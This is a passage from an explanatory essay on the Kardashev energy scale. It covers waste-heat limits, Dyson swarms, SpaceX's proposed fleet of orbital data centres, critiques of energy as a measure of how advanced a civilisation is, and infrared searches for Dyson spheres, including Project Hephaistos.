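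The accounting method matters here, unlike in ratings of humanity today. The substitution method at 40% would count 4,000 TW of solar electricity as 10,000 TW, so panels on three quarters of the land would be enough for Type 1.0, even though the amounts of electricity and heat would be the same.

Type 1.0 therefore does not seem feasible on Earth's surface if people want to keep anything like the present climate and landscape. Solar power would need too much space, and fission or fusion would release too much heat. A civilisation that accepted another 1 °C of warming could release between 700 and 1,700 TW of new heat, depending on climate feedbacks, which would give it a rating of about 0.9.

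### Balbi and Lingam's growth model

Balbi and Lingam combine the temperature equation with growth at a constant rate. They start in 1800 with 6,000 TWh a year, or 0.68 TW, and try rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. Two levels of warming serve as thresholds:

- At about 6 °C, simulations of food webs and other links between species suggest that biodiversity could collapse worldwide. Other studies put the limit for heat stress in humans and many other species at 10 to 12 °C.
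- At about 42 °C, the surface would reach 330 kelvins and a *moist greenhouse* could begin. So much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans.

In the equation without feedbacks, warming of 6 °C takes 10,400 TW, almost exactly Type 1.0, and warming of 42 °C takes 88,000 TW. The dates below are calculated from the paper's equations, first with its starting point and then with the actual figure for 2025.

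| Growth per year | Power the curve gives for 2025 | 6 °C, from 1800 | 42 °C, from 1800 | 6 °C, from 2025 | 42 °C, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 TW | 2770 | 2980 | 2660 | 2870 |
| 2% | 59 TW | 2290 | 2390 | 2340 | 2450 |
| 3% | 530 TW | 2130 | 2200 | 2240 | 2310 |

None of the three curves passes near today's 19 TW, because growth since 1800 has averaged about 1.5% a year. A projection for humanity is more useful if it starts from 2025. At 1.4% annual growth, the average for the last decade, the two dates would be about 2480 and 2630.

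The conclusion that exponential growth ruins a planet within roughly a thousand years is robust because the time depends on a logarithm. At 2% growth, technology that cut waste heat to a tenth of the energy used would delay either threshold by only 116 years. Feedbacks would make both dates earlier.

#### A doubtful ceiling

Balbi and Lingam also calculate the highest rating a planet-bound civilisation could reach, using the range of starlight in which a planet can keep liquid water. They get between 0.85 and 0.9 for every type of star they tried. A civilisation in that range would release only 0.6 to 2 W/m² of waste heat, less than today's greenhouse forcing. Their own temperature equation gives 0.2 to 0.6 °C of warming from this heat, far too little for a planet to lose its water.

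A missing conversion would explain the result. Astronomers often express the limits of this habitable zone as multiples of the sunlight Earth receives. Leaving out the factor of 1,360 W/m² lowers the rating by 0.31, so the ceiling should probably be about 1.16 to 1.21. The same correction would add about 725 years to the longest survival times at 1% growth, putting them above the published limit of 1,000 years.

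The thresholds of 6 and 42 °C do not depend on that calculation. They give ratings of 1.00 and 1.09.

### Ways around the heat limit

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can continue that growth until it makes its planet uninhabitable, slow the growth, or move energy use into space.

Slowing down can mean zero growth, a deliberate reduction, or a change from exponential to slower growth. A collapse short of extinction would have the same effect. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since growth that never levels off eventually reaches the threshold.

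One proposal is to block some sunlight to make room for waste heat. Offsetting the 19.6 W/m² of waste heat at Type 1.0 would require cutting the sunlight Earth absorbs by 8%. A sunshade in space would need an area of at least 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could have the same effect, but people would have to keep replacing them. The most extreme option is to widen Earth's orbit by about 4%, or 6.5 million kilometres. All of these would also reduce the output of solar panels on the ground.

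Moving to another habitable planet would take too long. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that making another world habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that reaching the nearest stars with chemical rockets would take about as long. Humanity could sooner move its energy use to structures in space or to lifeless worlds, where the waste heat would harm nobody.

### Dyson's proposal

The usual reply to the heat limit is that a civilisation could use energy away from its planet. The best-known version of this argument predates Kardashev's scale and comes from a short paper on civilisations that outgrow their planets, which the physicist Freeman Dyson published in *Science* in 1960. He calculated that growth of 1% a year would multiply a civilisation's power use by a trillion in about 3,000 years, by which time it would need the whole output of its star.

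Dyson suggested taking Jupiter apart and spreading its material around the Sun in a shell two to three metres thick, at twice Earth's distance. Dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Dyson soon explained that a solid shell could not hold together and that he meant a swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit.

The swarm would still have to radiate as much power as it captures, or it would keep getting hotter. A shell that radiated only outwards would settle at about 5 °C at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, but at about 120 °C at Earth's distance, too hot for people and most electronics. Dyson expected the heat to leave as infrared light, so astronomers look for such swarms at infrared wavelengths.

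A smaller installation in space can also lose heat only by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A black surface at 50 °C emits 617 W/m² from each side. Getting rid of 10,000 TW at that temperature would take flat radiators covering 8 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Australia. Hotter radiators could be much smaller, because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, but computer chips need to stay fairly cool.

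### SpaceX's million satellites

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to one million satellites as AI data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the fleet as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

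The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. The approval is conditional, and the FCC deferred its decision on part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half the fleet by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC also took up the comparison with Kardashev's scale, saying the project promises to bring humanity closer to a Type II civilisation, according to Imperatrice's *« Civilisation de Kardachev de type II »* (2026).

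#### The fleet's power

The filings allow an estimate of the fleet's power:

1. In a letter to the FCC of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) gives a mass of 3,000 kg for each satellite below 600 km.
2. The application assumes 100 kW of computing power per tonne, in a passage quoted by Zlatev (2026), in *SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit*. A three-tonne satellite would therefore have 300 kW.
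3. One million such satellites would have 300 GW, or 0.3 TW.

Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 120 GW for the whole fleet, or 120 kW per satellite.

The dimensions in SpaceX's letter make 120 kW per satellite more plausible than 300 kW. Each satellite has an area of 800 square metres, made up of 100 for the body and radiator and 700 for the solar panels. The panels would receive 952 kW of sunlight, so they would need to be 32% efficient to generate 300 kW, but only 13% efficient to generate 120 kW. Commercial thin-film panels fall well short of 32%, and the letter describes the panels on the company's existing Starlink satellites as thin-film.

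The radiator supports the same conclusion. If its 100 square metres radiate from both sides, it can shed 120 kW at about 50 °C, but it would have to reach 130 °C to shed 300 kW. Both checks assume that satellites in higher orbits will resemble those below 600 km, although SpaceX plans several versions.

Even the 120 GW figure is a capacity, and the fleet's average power might be nearer 100 GW. About half the positions in SpaceX's plan are in orbits inclined at roughly 30 degrees, where a satellite can spend around a third of its time in Earth's shadow. The other half are in sun-synchronous orbits, some of which stay in sunlight almost continuously. The table uses the full capacities, so it slightly overstates the fleet's average power.

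| Comparison | Fleet of 0.12 TW | Fleet of 0.3 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's power use, 19.04 TW | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| World electricity consumption, 3.26 TW | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Type 1.0, 10^16 W | One part in 83,000 | One part in 33,000 |
| The Sun's output, 3.8 × 10^26 W | One part in 3.2 × 10^15 | One part in 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Rise in humanity's rating | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

At 120 GW, the fleet would have more power than all the world's data centres used in 2025, on either the IEA's or S&P's estimate, but humanity's power use grows by that much every six months. The fleet would bring humanity closer to Type II only in the sense that any new power station does, covering about 0.02% of the distance from 0.728 to 2.0 on the decimal scale.

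#### Cooling and waste heat in orbit

SpaceX writes on its website that "Heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space". The satellites do not need chillers or cooling towers, but their radiators add mass. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that new designs could radiate 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators from the era of the International Space Station. To radiate 120 kW, each satellite would need 330 to 700 kg of the new radiators or over 9 tonnes of the old ones, which is three times as much as the whole satellite weighs. Nobody has yet deployed the new designs at the necessary scale.

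SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) calls orbital data centres the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI. Global waste heat is not a reason to put data centres in orbit, because the same 120 GW on the ground would add 0.0002 W/m².

A fleet that used thousands of terawatts would also have to be much farther from Earth. In the planned low orbits, Earth fills between 25% and 30% of a satellite's sky, so a satellite that radiates evenly in all directions sends about that share of its heat to the planet.

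#### From one fleet to a swarm

According to Space Connect, SpaceX also claims a long-term path to much faster expansion, adding 1 TW of computing capacity a year with launches from Earth. Its Starship rocket would fly as often as once an hour and carry about 200 tonnes per flight. At that rate, it would launch 1.75 million tonnes a year, which at 100 kW per tonne gives 0.18 TW. Adding 1 TW a year would take larger rockets, more launches or lighter satellites.

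Satellites also wear out. If each lasted ten years and SpaceX added 1 TW a year, the fleet would level off at 10 TW, because every new satellite would then replace an old one. Humanity's rating would rise to about 0.75. An investment newsletter, *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, reports that part of chief executive Elon Musk's pay depends on data centres in space that draw at least 100 TW. To sustain 100 TW with ten-year satellites, SpaceX would have to launch 10 TW of new capacity every year.

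The company has been more cautious with investors, warning them that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

Type II would require far more material than Type I. At 120 kW per three-tonne satellite, a fleet with the power of Type 1.0 would weigh about 250 billion tonnes. Launching it at a million tonnes a year would take 250,000 years, but an asteroid 6 km across contains as much material. Surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance with satellites as light as SpaceX's would take 10^24 kg, about three times the mass of Mercury. The entire asteroid belt could supply roughly 0.2% of that. If people could mine the asteroids and build the satellites in space, this partial swarm would intercept almost 10^24 watts, tens of millions of times the power of Type 1.0.

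## Judging what an energy rating says about a civilisation

A swarm of satellites that intercepted 10^24 watts would raise humanity's Kardashev rating from 0.73 to 1.8, whether the power ran hospitals or went to waste. Writers who treat the rating, K, as a measure of how advanced a civilisation is rely on four assumptions:

- Energy use keeps growing as a civilisation develops.
- More power means more capability.
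- A civilisation can count as a single unit.
- Planet, star and galaxy are natural steps.

### Whether energy use keeps growing

Humanity's own record gives mixed support, since power use has grown about 30-fold since 1800 but more slowly since 1973.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that living things multiply until something stops them, as mould spreads to the edge of its dish. They define intelligent life as life that can overcome local shortages by using energy, as people do when they desalinate seawater. They argue that energy is, in practice, the only resource that limits the growth of an intelligent, spacefaring species.

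Critics reply that exponential growth cannot last. Haqq-Misra and Baum argued in 2009 that civilisations must either grow slowly or collapse. McInnes had earlier described a "light cage", a limit on expansion set by the speed of light. If a civilisation draws on all the stars in a sphere around its home and its needs grow by 1% a year, the sphere's volume must also grow by 1% a year, and its radius by a third of a percent. Once the radius reaches 300 light years, it must grow by one light year every year, so the frontier would have to move at the speed of light. At 1.4% growth, the limit is about 210 light years.

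Wright and colleagues accept that growth must eventually slow, but they see no reason it should end in collapse everywhere. A claim such as "civilisations choose to stop expanding" has to hold for every species, and for every culture within it, at all times. They call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy". In their model, each settled star system launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the ships travel at about the speed of today's space probes. Because stars drift past one another, the settlers still fill the galaxy within a billion years.

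This reasoning supports the claim that, if there are many civilisations, a few probably keep expanding. It gives no reason to expect any particular civilisation, such as ours, to do so. A civilisation that levelled off at a rating of 0.75 could be older and more skilled than one at 1.5.

### Efficiency and capability

The next table compares three imaginary societies whose people have equally warm homes, travel equally far and own the same goods.

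| Society | Useful energy | Efficiency | Power use | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful equipment | 10 TW | 25% | 40 TW | 0.760 |
| Efficient equipment | 10 TW | 80% | 12.5 TW | 0.710 |
| Efficient equipment and well-insulated buildings | 5 TW | 80% | 6.25 TW | 0.680 |

The society with the best technology has the lowest rating. The first and last societies' ratings differ by 0.08, more than half of humanity's rise since 1800. K is therefore a poor guide to which of two similar societies is more advanced.

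Efficiency matters less when the difference in power use is very large. A society that wasted 99% of its energy would use 100 times as much power as one that provided the same services with no losses, but it would rate only 0.2 higher on the decimal scale. A difference of one whole type corresponds to a factor of ten billion in power.

Some activities also require a minimum amount of energy that no technology can reduce. Taking Jupiter apart to build a Dyson swarm is one example, because the pieces have to escape the planet's gravity. At 19 TW, this would take humanity about 16 quadrillion years, more than a million times the age of the universe.

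Computation has a minimum cost too, at least when a computer erases information. The Landauer limit for erasing one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature:

1. At 300 kelvins (27 °C), the limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.
2. Humanity's 19.04 TW could therefore erase at most 6.6 × 10^33 bits per second at that temperature.
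3. A civilisation that erased 10^40 bits per second would need at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts, which rates 1.35.

Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum needed for computing, so civilisations could still differ greatly in efficiency. A civilisation whose computers used a thousand times the minimum would rate 0.3 higher than one that did the same computing at the minimum.

The minimum power needed for computing falls with temperature. At 30 kelvins, the same work would take a tenth of the power needed at 300 kelvins, but each square metre of radiator would emit only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the radiators would need a thousand times the area. Even at 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, the Kardashev rating would fall by only 0.2.

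In principle, a computer could avoid the limit by never erasing anything. It would have to store every intermediate result or clear those results by running its steps backwards, and correcting errors would still require some erasure.

The power a civilisation uses limits some of what it can do. For example, a civilisation with a low rating cannot dismantle planets. However, a high rating does not show that a civilisation uses its energy for anything useful.

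### Counting a civilisation as one unit

The same 19 TW could supply 2.2 billion people at the average power use per person of the United States or 22 billion at that of India, and either civilisation would rate 0.728 on the Kardashev scale.

Combined power use becomes a worse guide to what a civilisation can do as distances grow. Ten billion Type 2.0 civilisations in one galaxy, all unaware of each other, would together use 10^36 watts. The galaxy would rate 3.0, although nobody in it could do more than a Type 2.0 civilisation can.

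Wright and colleagues expect the settlers of a galaxy to form separate cultures even if they share an origin, and call the collection a "supercivilisation". No government can coordinate people when messages between them take longer than a lifetime to arrive. Type III is therefore better read as a description of a galaxy than of a society.

### Planet, star and galaxy as steps

Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, defends the scale's three steps by pointing out that matter in the universe clumps into planets, stars and galaxies. These are the main classes of object astronomers observe, and life probably depends on them.

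This is a good reason to sort search targets that way, but it does not show that civilisations pass through the steps in order. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times humanity's power use. By contrast, the nearest star is only a few thousand times farther away than humanity's most distant probes, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015). A civilisation might therefore settle other stars long before it captured most of its own star's light.

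The steps also have no fixed size. Ćirković notes that most stars are dimmer than the Sun and argues that the wattages should not be taken literally. He also raises the possibility that a civilisation could use dark matter as fuel and so would not need to live near bright stars, though this depends on physics nobody has yet established.

### Scales that measure something else

Several writers have proposed measures other than power. Sagan used letters for stored information, with A for a million bits and each later letter for ten times more. Gray adapted the decimal formula to count people and the mass of everything a civilisation has built. The physicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest structures they can control, from Type I-minus (objects of their own size) through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to Type Omega-minus (space and time).

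| Scale | Humanity's place | Example of a different ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan's letters | I or J in 1973, M to P in 2015 | A frugal society with large archives comes above a wasteful one with small archives |
| Gray's population scale, log10(people) / 10 | 0.99 | India comes above the United States |
| Gray's construction scale, (log10(tonnes) − 6) / 10 | 0.75 | A society with many old buildings comes above one with more power but few structures |
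| Barrow's scale | About III-minus | A low-power society that builds atom by atom comes above ours |

Whether India or the United States ranks higher depends on the scale. India has about four times as many people, so it scores 0.92 on the population scale, against 0.85 for the United States. But it uses less than half as much energy, so its Kardashev rating is 0.61, against 0.65 for the United States.

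Information has grown much faster than power. Sagan estimated humanity's store at 10^14 to 10^15 bits, and Gray's figures for 2015 imply 10^18 to 10^21. Part of the increase comes from counting film and computer storage as well as books. Bits are also a crude measure of knowledge. An hour of video at five million bits per second contains as many bits as 18,000 publications at Kardashev's estimate of a million bits each. Sagan also misapplied his own scale when he rated humanity "0.7 H", because H stands for 10^13 bits, which is less than he estimated.

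Information and buildings accumulate, while power has to be supplied continuously. If a civilisation died out, its power use would fall to zero, but its structures would still count on Gray's construction scale. This matters to astronomers because, as Vidal and colleagues point out, traces of technology could long outlast the civilisation that made them.

Barrow's scale comes closest to the everyday meaning of "advanced", but humans didn't reach its levels in order. Chemists made new molecules long before biologists edited genes, and physicists split atomic nuclei decades before anyone moved a single atom into place.

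Other schemes combine several qualities. Kecskes ranked civilisations partly by where they live and travel, from planet dwellers to inhabitants of interstellar space. Galántai ranked them by the size of the disaster they could survive. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) proposes measuring the quality of energy use on a second axis, alongside the quantity. Two axes could distinguish a wasteful society from an efficient one, which neither power alone nor Gurovich's ratio of power to Bitcoin calculations can do reliably. However, nobody on Earth could measure the quality of energy use in a civilisation at another star.

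### Ćirković's defence and repairs

Ćirković accepts that the scale is crude but argues that a search needs a crude scale. Linnaeus classified species before Darwin explained where they came from, even though Linnaeus himself was mistaken about their origin. Astronomers can likewise sort possible targets before they know whether any exist. Power is a good basis for sorting because it affects how easily astronomers could detect a civilisation, whereas robustness or wisdom may not.

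He proposes several repairs:

- *More attention to Types 2.x.* A Type III civilisation in the Milky Way would be the easiest to find, but astronomers would already have noticed it. Civilisations like ours could be common but are very hard to detect. He conjectures that the best targets lie in between, at the lower end of the range from 2 to 3.
- *Detectability that grows faster than size.* A civilisation spread over five planetary systems should be easier to find than five civilisations with one system each, because traffic and messages between the systems add further signs.
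- *More levels.* His extended table runs from Type 0, before technology, to Type 4 for the observable universe and Type 5 for a multiverse.

The first repair is the most useful because it makes the scale a guide to where to look. The upper levels add little because no observation can currently test them. The table puts humanity at about 0.8, while his own formula gives 0.72 for 2012. A rating of 0.8 would require about six times as much power.

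Ćirković also describes cases in which the scale would fail. In one, which he calls "Introdus" after an idea in a novel by Greg Egan, people live as software on tiny, efficient computers and give off almost no heat. In another, from the film *Forbidden Planet*, a vanished species has left an enormous machine hidden underground. He considers such exceptions too few and too strange to matter much in practice. But the number of exceptions people have imagined is weak evidence of how often they occur, and the efficiency of computers is a reason to take the first case seriously.

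### Searching for waste heat

Voros (2014), in *Galactic-scale macro-engineering*, recalls Dyson's 1966 rule that those searching for other civilisations should think of the biggest artificial activities that physics allows and look for those. Dyson was interested in the most conspicuous civilisation in a million, not the average one. The Kardashev scale is better suited to this kind of search than to measuring progress, because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses becomes heat, whatever its intentions.

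| Search | Sample | Sign of a large civilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby stars, 1991–2004 | 545 stars within about 80 light years | Too much infrared light for the type of star | No nearly complete Dyson spheres |
| Infrared sources, 2009 | 11,000 sources | Spectrum of a single warm surface, at 100 to 600 kelvins | A few weak candidates, probably dusty or ageing stars |
| Galaxies, 1999 | 163 galaxies | At least 75% of the starlight missing | None |
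| Galaxies, 2015 | About 100,000 galaxies | Waste heat above 85% of the starlight | None, but 50 could exceed 50% |
| Stars, 2024 | About 5 million stars within 1,000 light years | Infrared excess that fits a partial Dyson sphere | Seven candidates |

Griffith and colleagues used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths, for the 2015 survey. They fitted each galaxy with a model of old stars plus waste heat at a single temperature. Galaxies also contain dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared much as a Dyson swarm would. They counted this glow as waste heat from technology, so their results are upper limits. The 50 galaxies that could exceed 50% are probably forming stars rapidly behind thick dust.

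The 85% limit assumes that the energy comes from starlight. A galaxy at the limit would show 15 units of starlight and 85 of heat, a ratio of 1 to 5.7. If the civilisation used another source and blocked no starlight, it could use 5.7 times as much power as all the galaxy's stars emit and still show the same ratio.

Even the lower limit does not rule out a Type 3.0 civilisation, which would use 4% to 11% as much power as the Milky Way's stars emit. Kardashev's original Type III would use 40 times as much power as Type 3.0 and be much easier to detect. The second paper in the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), reported that very few WISE galaxies, if any, could have waste heat above 40% of their starlight, and concluded that civilisations with such large energy supplies are very rare.

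The ease of detecting waste heat therefore depends on both total power and the share of the host star's or galaxy's light that becomes heat. In an elliptical galaxy with almost no dust, astronomers could detect the heat if a few percent of the light were converted. The seven stars from the 2024 search are red dwarfs that emit a few percent of the Sun's power or less. A structure that captured a tenth of the light from one of them would rate about 1.8, far below Type 3.0, but astronomers could detect it in that search because the star is close and normally gives off little infrared light.

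### The Dyson-sphere candidates

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, identified the seven candidates. Their infrared light matched models of structures at 100 to 275 kelvins that captured 7% to 17% of their star's light.

Dust around a young star could have produced a similar excess. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the seven stars and three similar ones were young. Their masses, sizes and surface gravities were normal for mature red dwarfs. The spectra available for some of them showed no signs of youth, apart from one weak emission line that ordinary stellar activity could explain.

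That left the possibility that the heat came from something behind the stars. WISE has a resolution of only 6 to 12 arcseconds at the wavelengths where the excess appeared (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it can merge a nearby star and a distant galaxy into one source. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) corrected for each star's movement between observations, then compared its precise position with the centre of the infrared light. They also looked for faint neighbours in deeper images.

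The James Webb Space Telescope then observed candidates D and E in July and September 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere with the expected temperature would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the stars supplied about 2% of the light from candidate D and 10% of the light from candidate E.

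| Candidates | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images and spectra of background galaxies | Explained |
| G | Radio images of an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away | Explained |
| B and C | A radio source near B and a faint neighbour beside C | Probably background galaxies |
| A | A nearby radio source | Suggestive of a background galaxy |
| H and J | Marginal signs in archival data | Uncertain |
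| F and I | No clear signs in archival data | Open |

Candidates F and I are weaker than their "open" status suggests, because the archival study also found no clear contamination in D and E, and Webb later found a galaxy behind each of those two.

#### Why the first estimate was too low

The 2024 search team had judged that background galaxies could account for only a few candidates. They estimated that there were about 15,000 suitable galaxies per steradian, a unit of sky area, which gives a given star a 0.0012% chance of having one within 3.25 arcseconds. For the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, they calculated 2.4 chance alignments.

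Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have entered that group of 200,000 only because a background galaxy made them look bright enough. Applying the fraction to all 5 million stars gives 60 alignments, which they also consider too high because other steps in the search would have removed many of the galaxies.

Galaxies could plausibly explain all the candidates, but nobody has shown that there are enough of them. Candidate D's galaxy resembles a rare type in which a black hole heats thick dust. Counts of such galaxies fall well short of the number required, but they cover brighter galaxies than those behind most of the candidates, and fainter ones should be more common.

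Ćirković predicted that better detectors would find more and more cases that are hard to explain by natural causes. So far, Project Hephaistos has shown that a larger sample also produces more coincidences. Among 5 million stars, a one-in-a-million alignment should occur about five times.

### What null results show about growth

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring civilisation would fill its galaxy quickly compared with the galaxy's age. If so, nearly every galaxy should be either empty or full. Wright and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of inhabited galaxies would be partly settled at any given time, since settling a galaxy would take about 100 million years and galaxies are around 10 billion years old.

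The survey of 100,000 galaxies tests a version of this idea in which the settlers also capture most of the starlight. It found no galaxy where they capture more than 85%. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such galaxies contain a civilisation capturing that much, provided that the heat leaves at wavelengths WISE can detect. Unlimited growth in energy use is therefore not common in these galaxies.

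The survey cannot explain its result, because the number of large civilisations depends on both how many arise and how far each one grows, and the result limits only the combination. It is consistent with humanity being alone in the universe, or with every galaxy having thousands of civilisations that level off at a rating of 0.8. Even a Type 1.0 civilisation would use only one part in 38 billion of the light of a star like the Sun, far too little for these surveys to detect.

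Gurovich's suggestion that slow growth explains the lack of confirmed Dyson spheres is therefore one of several possible explanations. Wright and colleagues list others, including energy supplies below the detection threshold and heat released at low temperatures. Low temperatures would suit computing, because computers at 30 kelvins would need less energy to erase each bit. Their heat would peak at a wavelength of about 100 micrometres, well beyond WISE's longest band, at 22 micrometres.

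Null results are also weak evidence about humanity's next few centuries, because growth that ended at 20 TW, 100 TW or Type 1.0 would look the same from another galaxy.

### Climbing the scale as a goal

Kardashev's scale describes power use, and nothing in his definitions makes a higher type better. Some people still treat moving up the scale as a goal, as SpaceX did in its satellite application.

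Advocates have serious reasons for wanting more energy, the simplest of which is poverty. Giving all 8.2 billion people the average per-person energy supply of the United States would take about 71 TW, a rating of 0.785. Western Europe's level would take about 41 TW, or 0.761. More efficient equipment could provide the same services with less energy.

This argument supports growth only to a level well below Type 1.0. At Type 1.0, each person alive today would have 1.2 million watts, about 140 times the American average. Only a much larger population, enormous amounts of computing or projects in space could justify growing further.

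Survival is another reason. Wright and colleagues argue that a self-sufficient colony could repopulate Earth after a disaster, and that settling other stars would protect humanity from even larger disasters. But this protection comes from the settlements' independence, so a small self-sufficient colony could provide it while adding almost nothing to K. A million satellites that depended on Earth would raise K without providing a refuge.

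The search for advanced civilisations could benefit humanity in two ways that don't require it to use more energy. Voros values the search because it encourages people to think much further ahead, a habit he sees as a reason for hope about humanity's future. Ćirković hopes it will help people agree on the ecological and ethical conditions for long-term survival.

Critics such as Kecskes object to the idea that "bigger is better". Their objection has a practical basis on Earth, where waste heat limits how much power humanity can use. Growth in space would avoid that limit, but the question of what the extra power is for would remain.

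A target expressed in K also creates poor incentives. A government could raise its country's rating by leaving buildings uninsulated or by replacing wind farms with coal power stations of equal output. Replacing gas boilers with heat pumps would lower the rating. Targets for warm homes, transport, computing or self-sufficient settlements would avoid this, because governments would then have a reason to meet them with less power.
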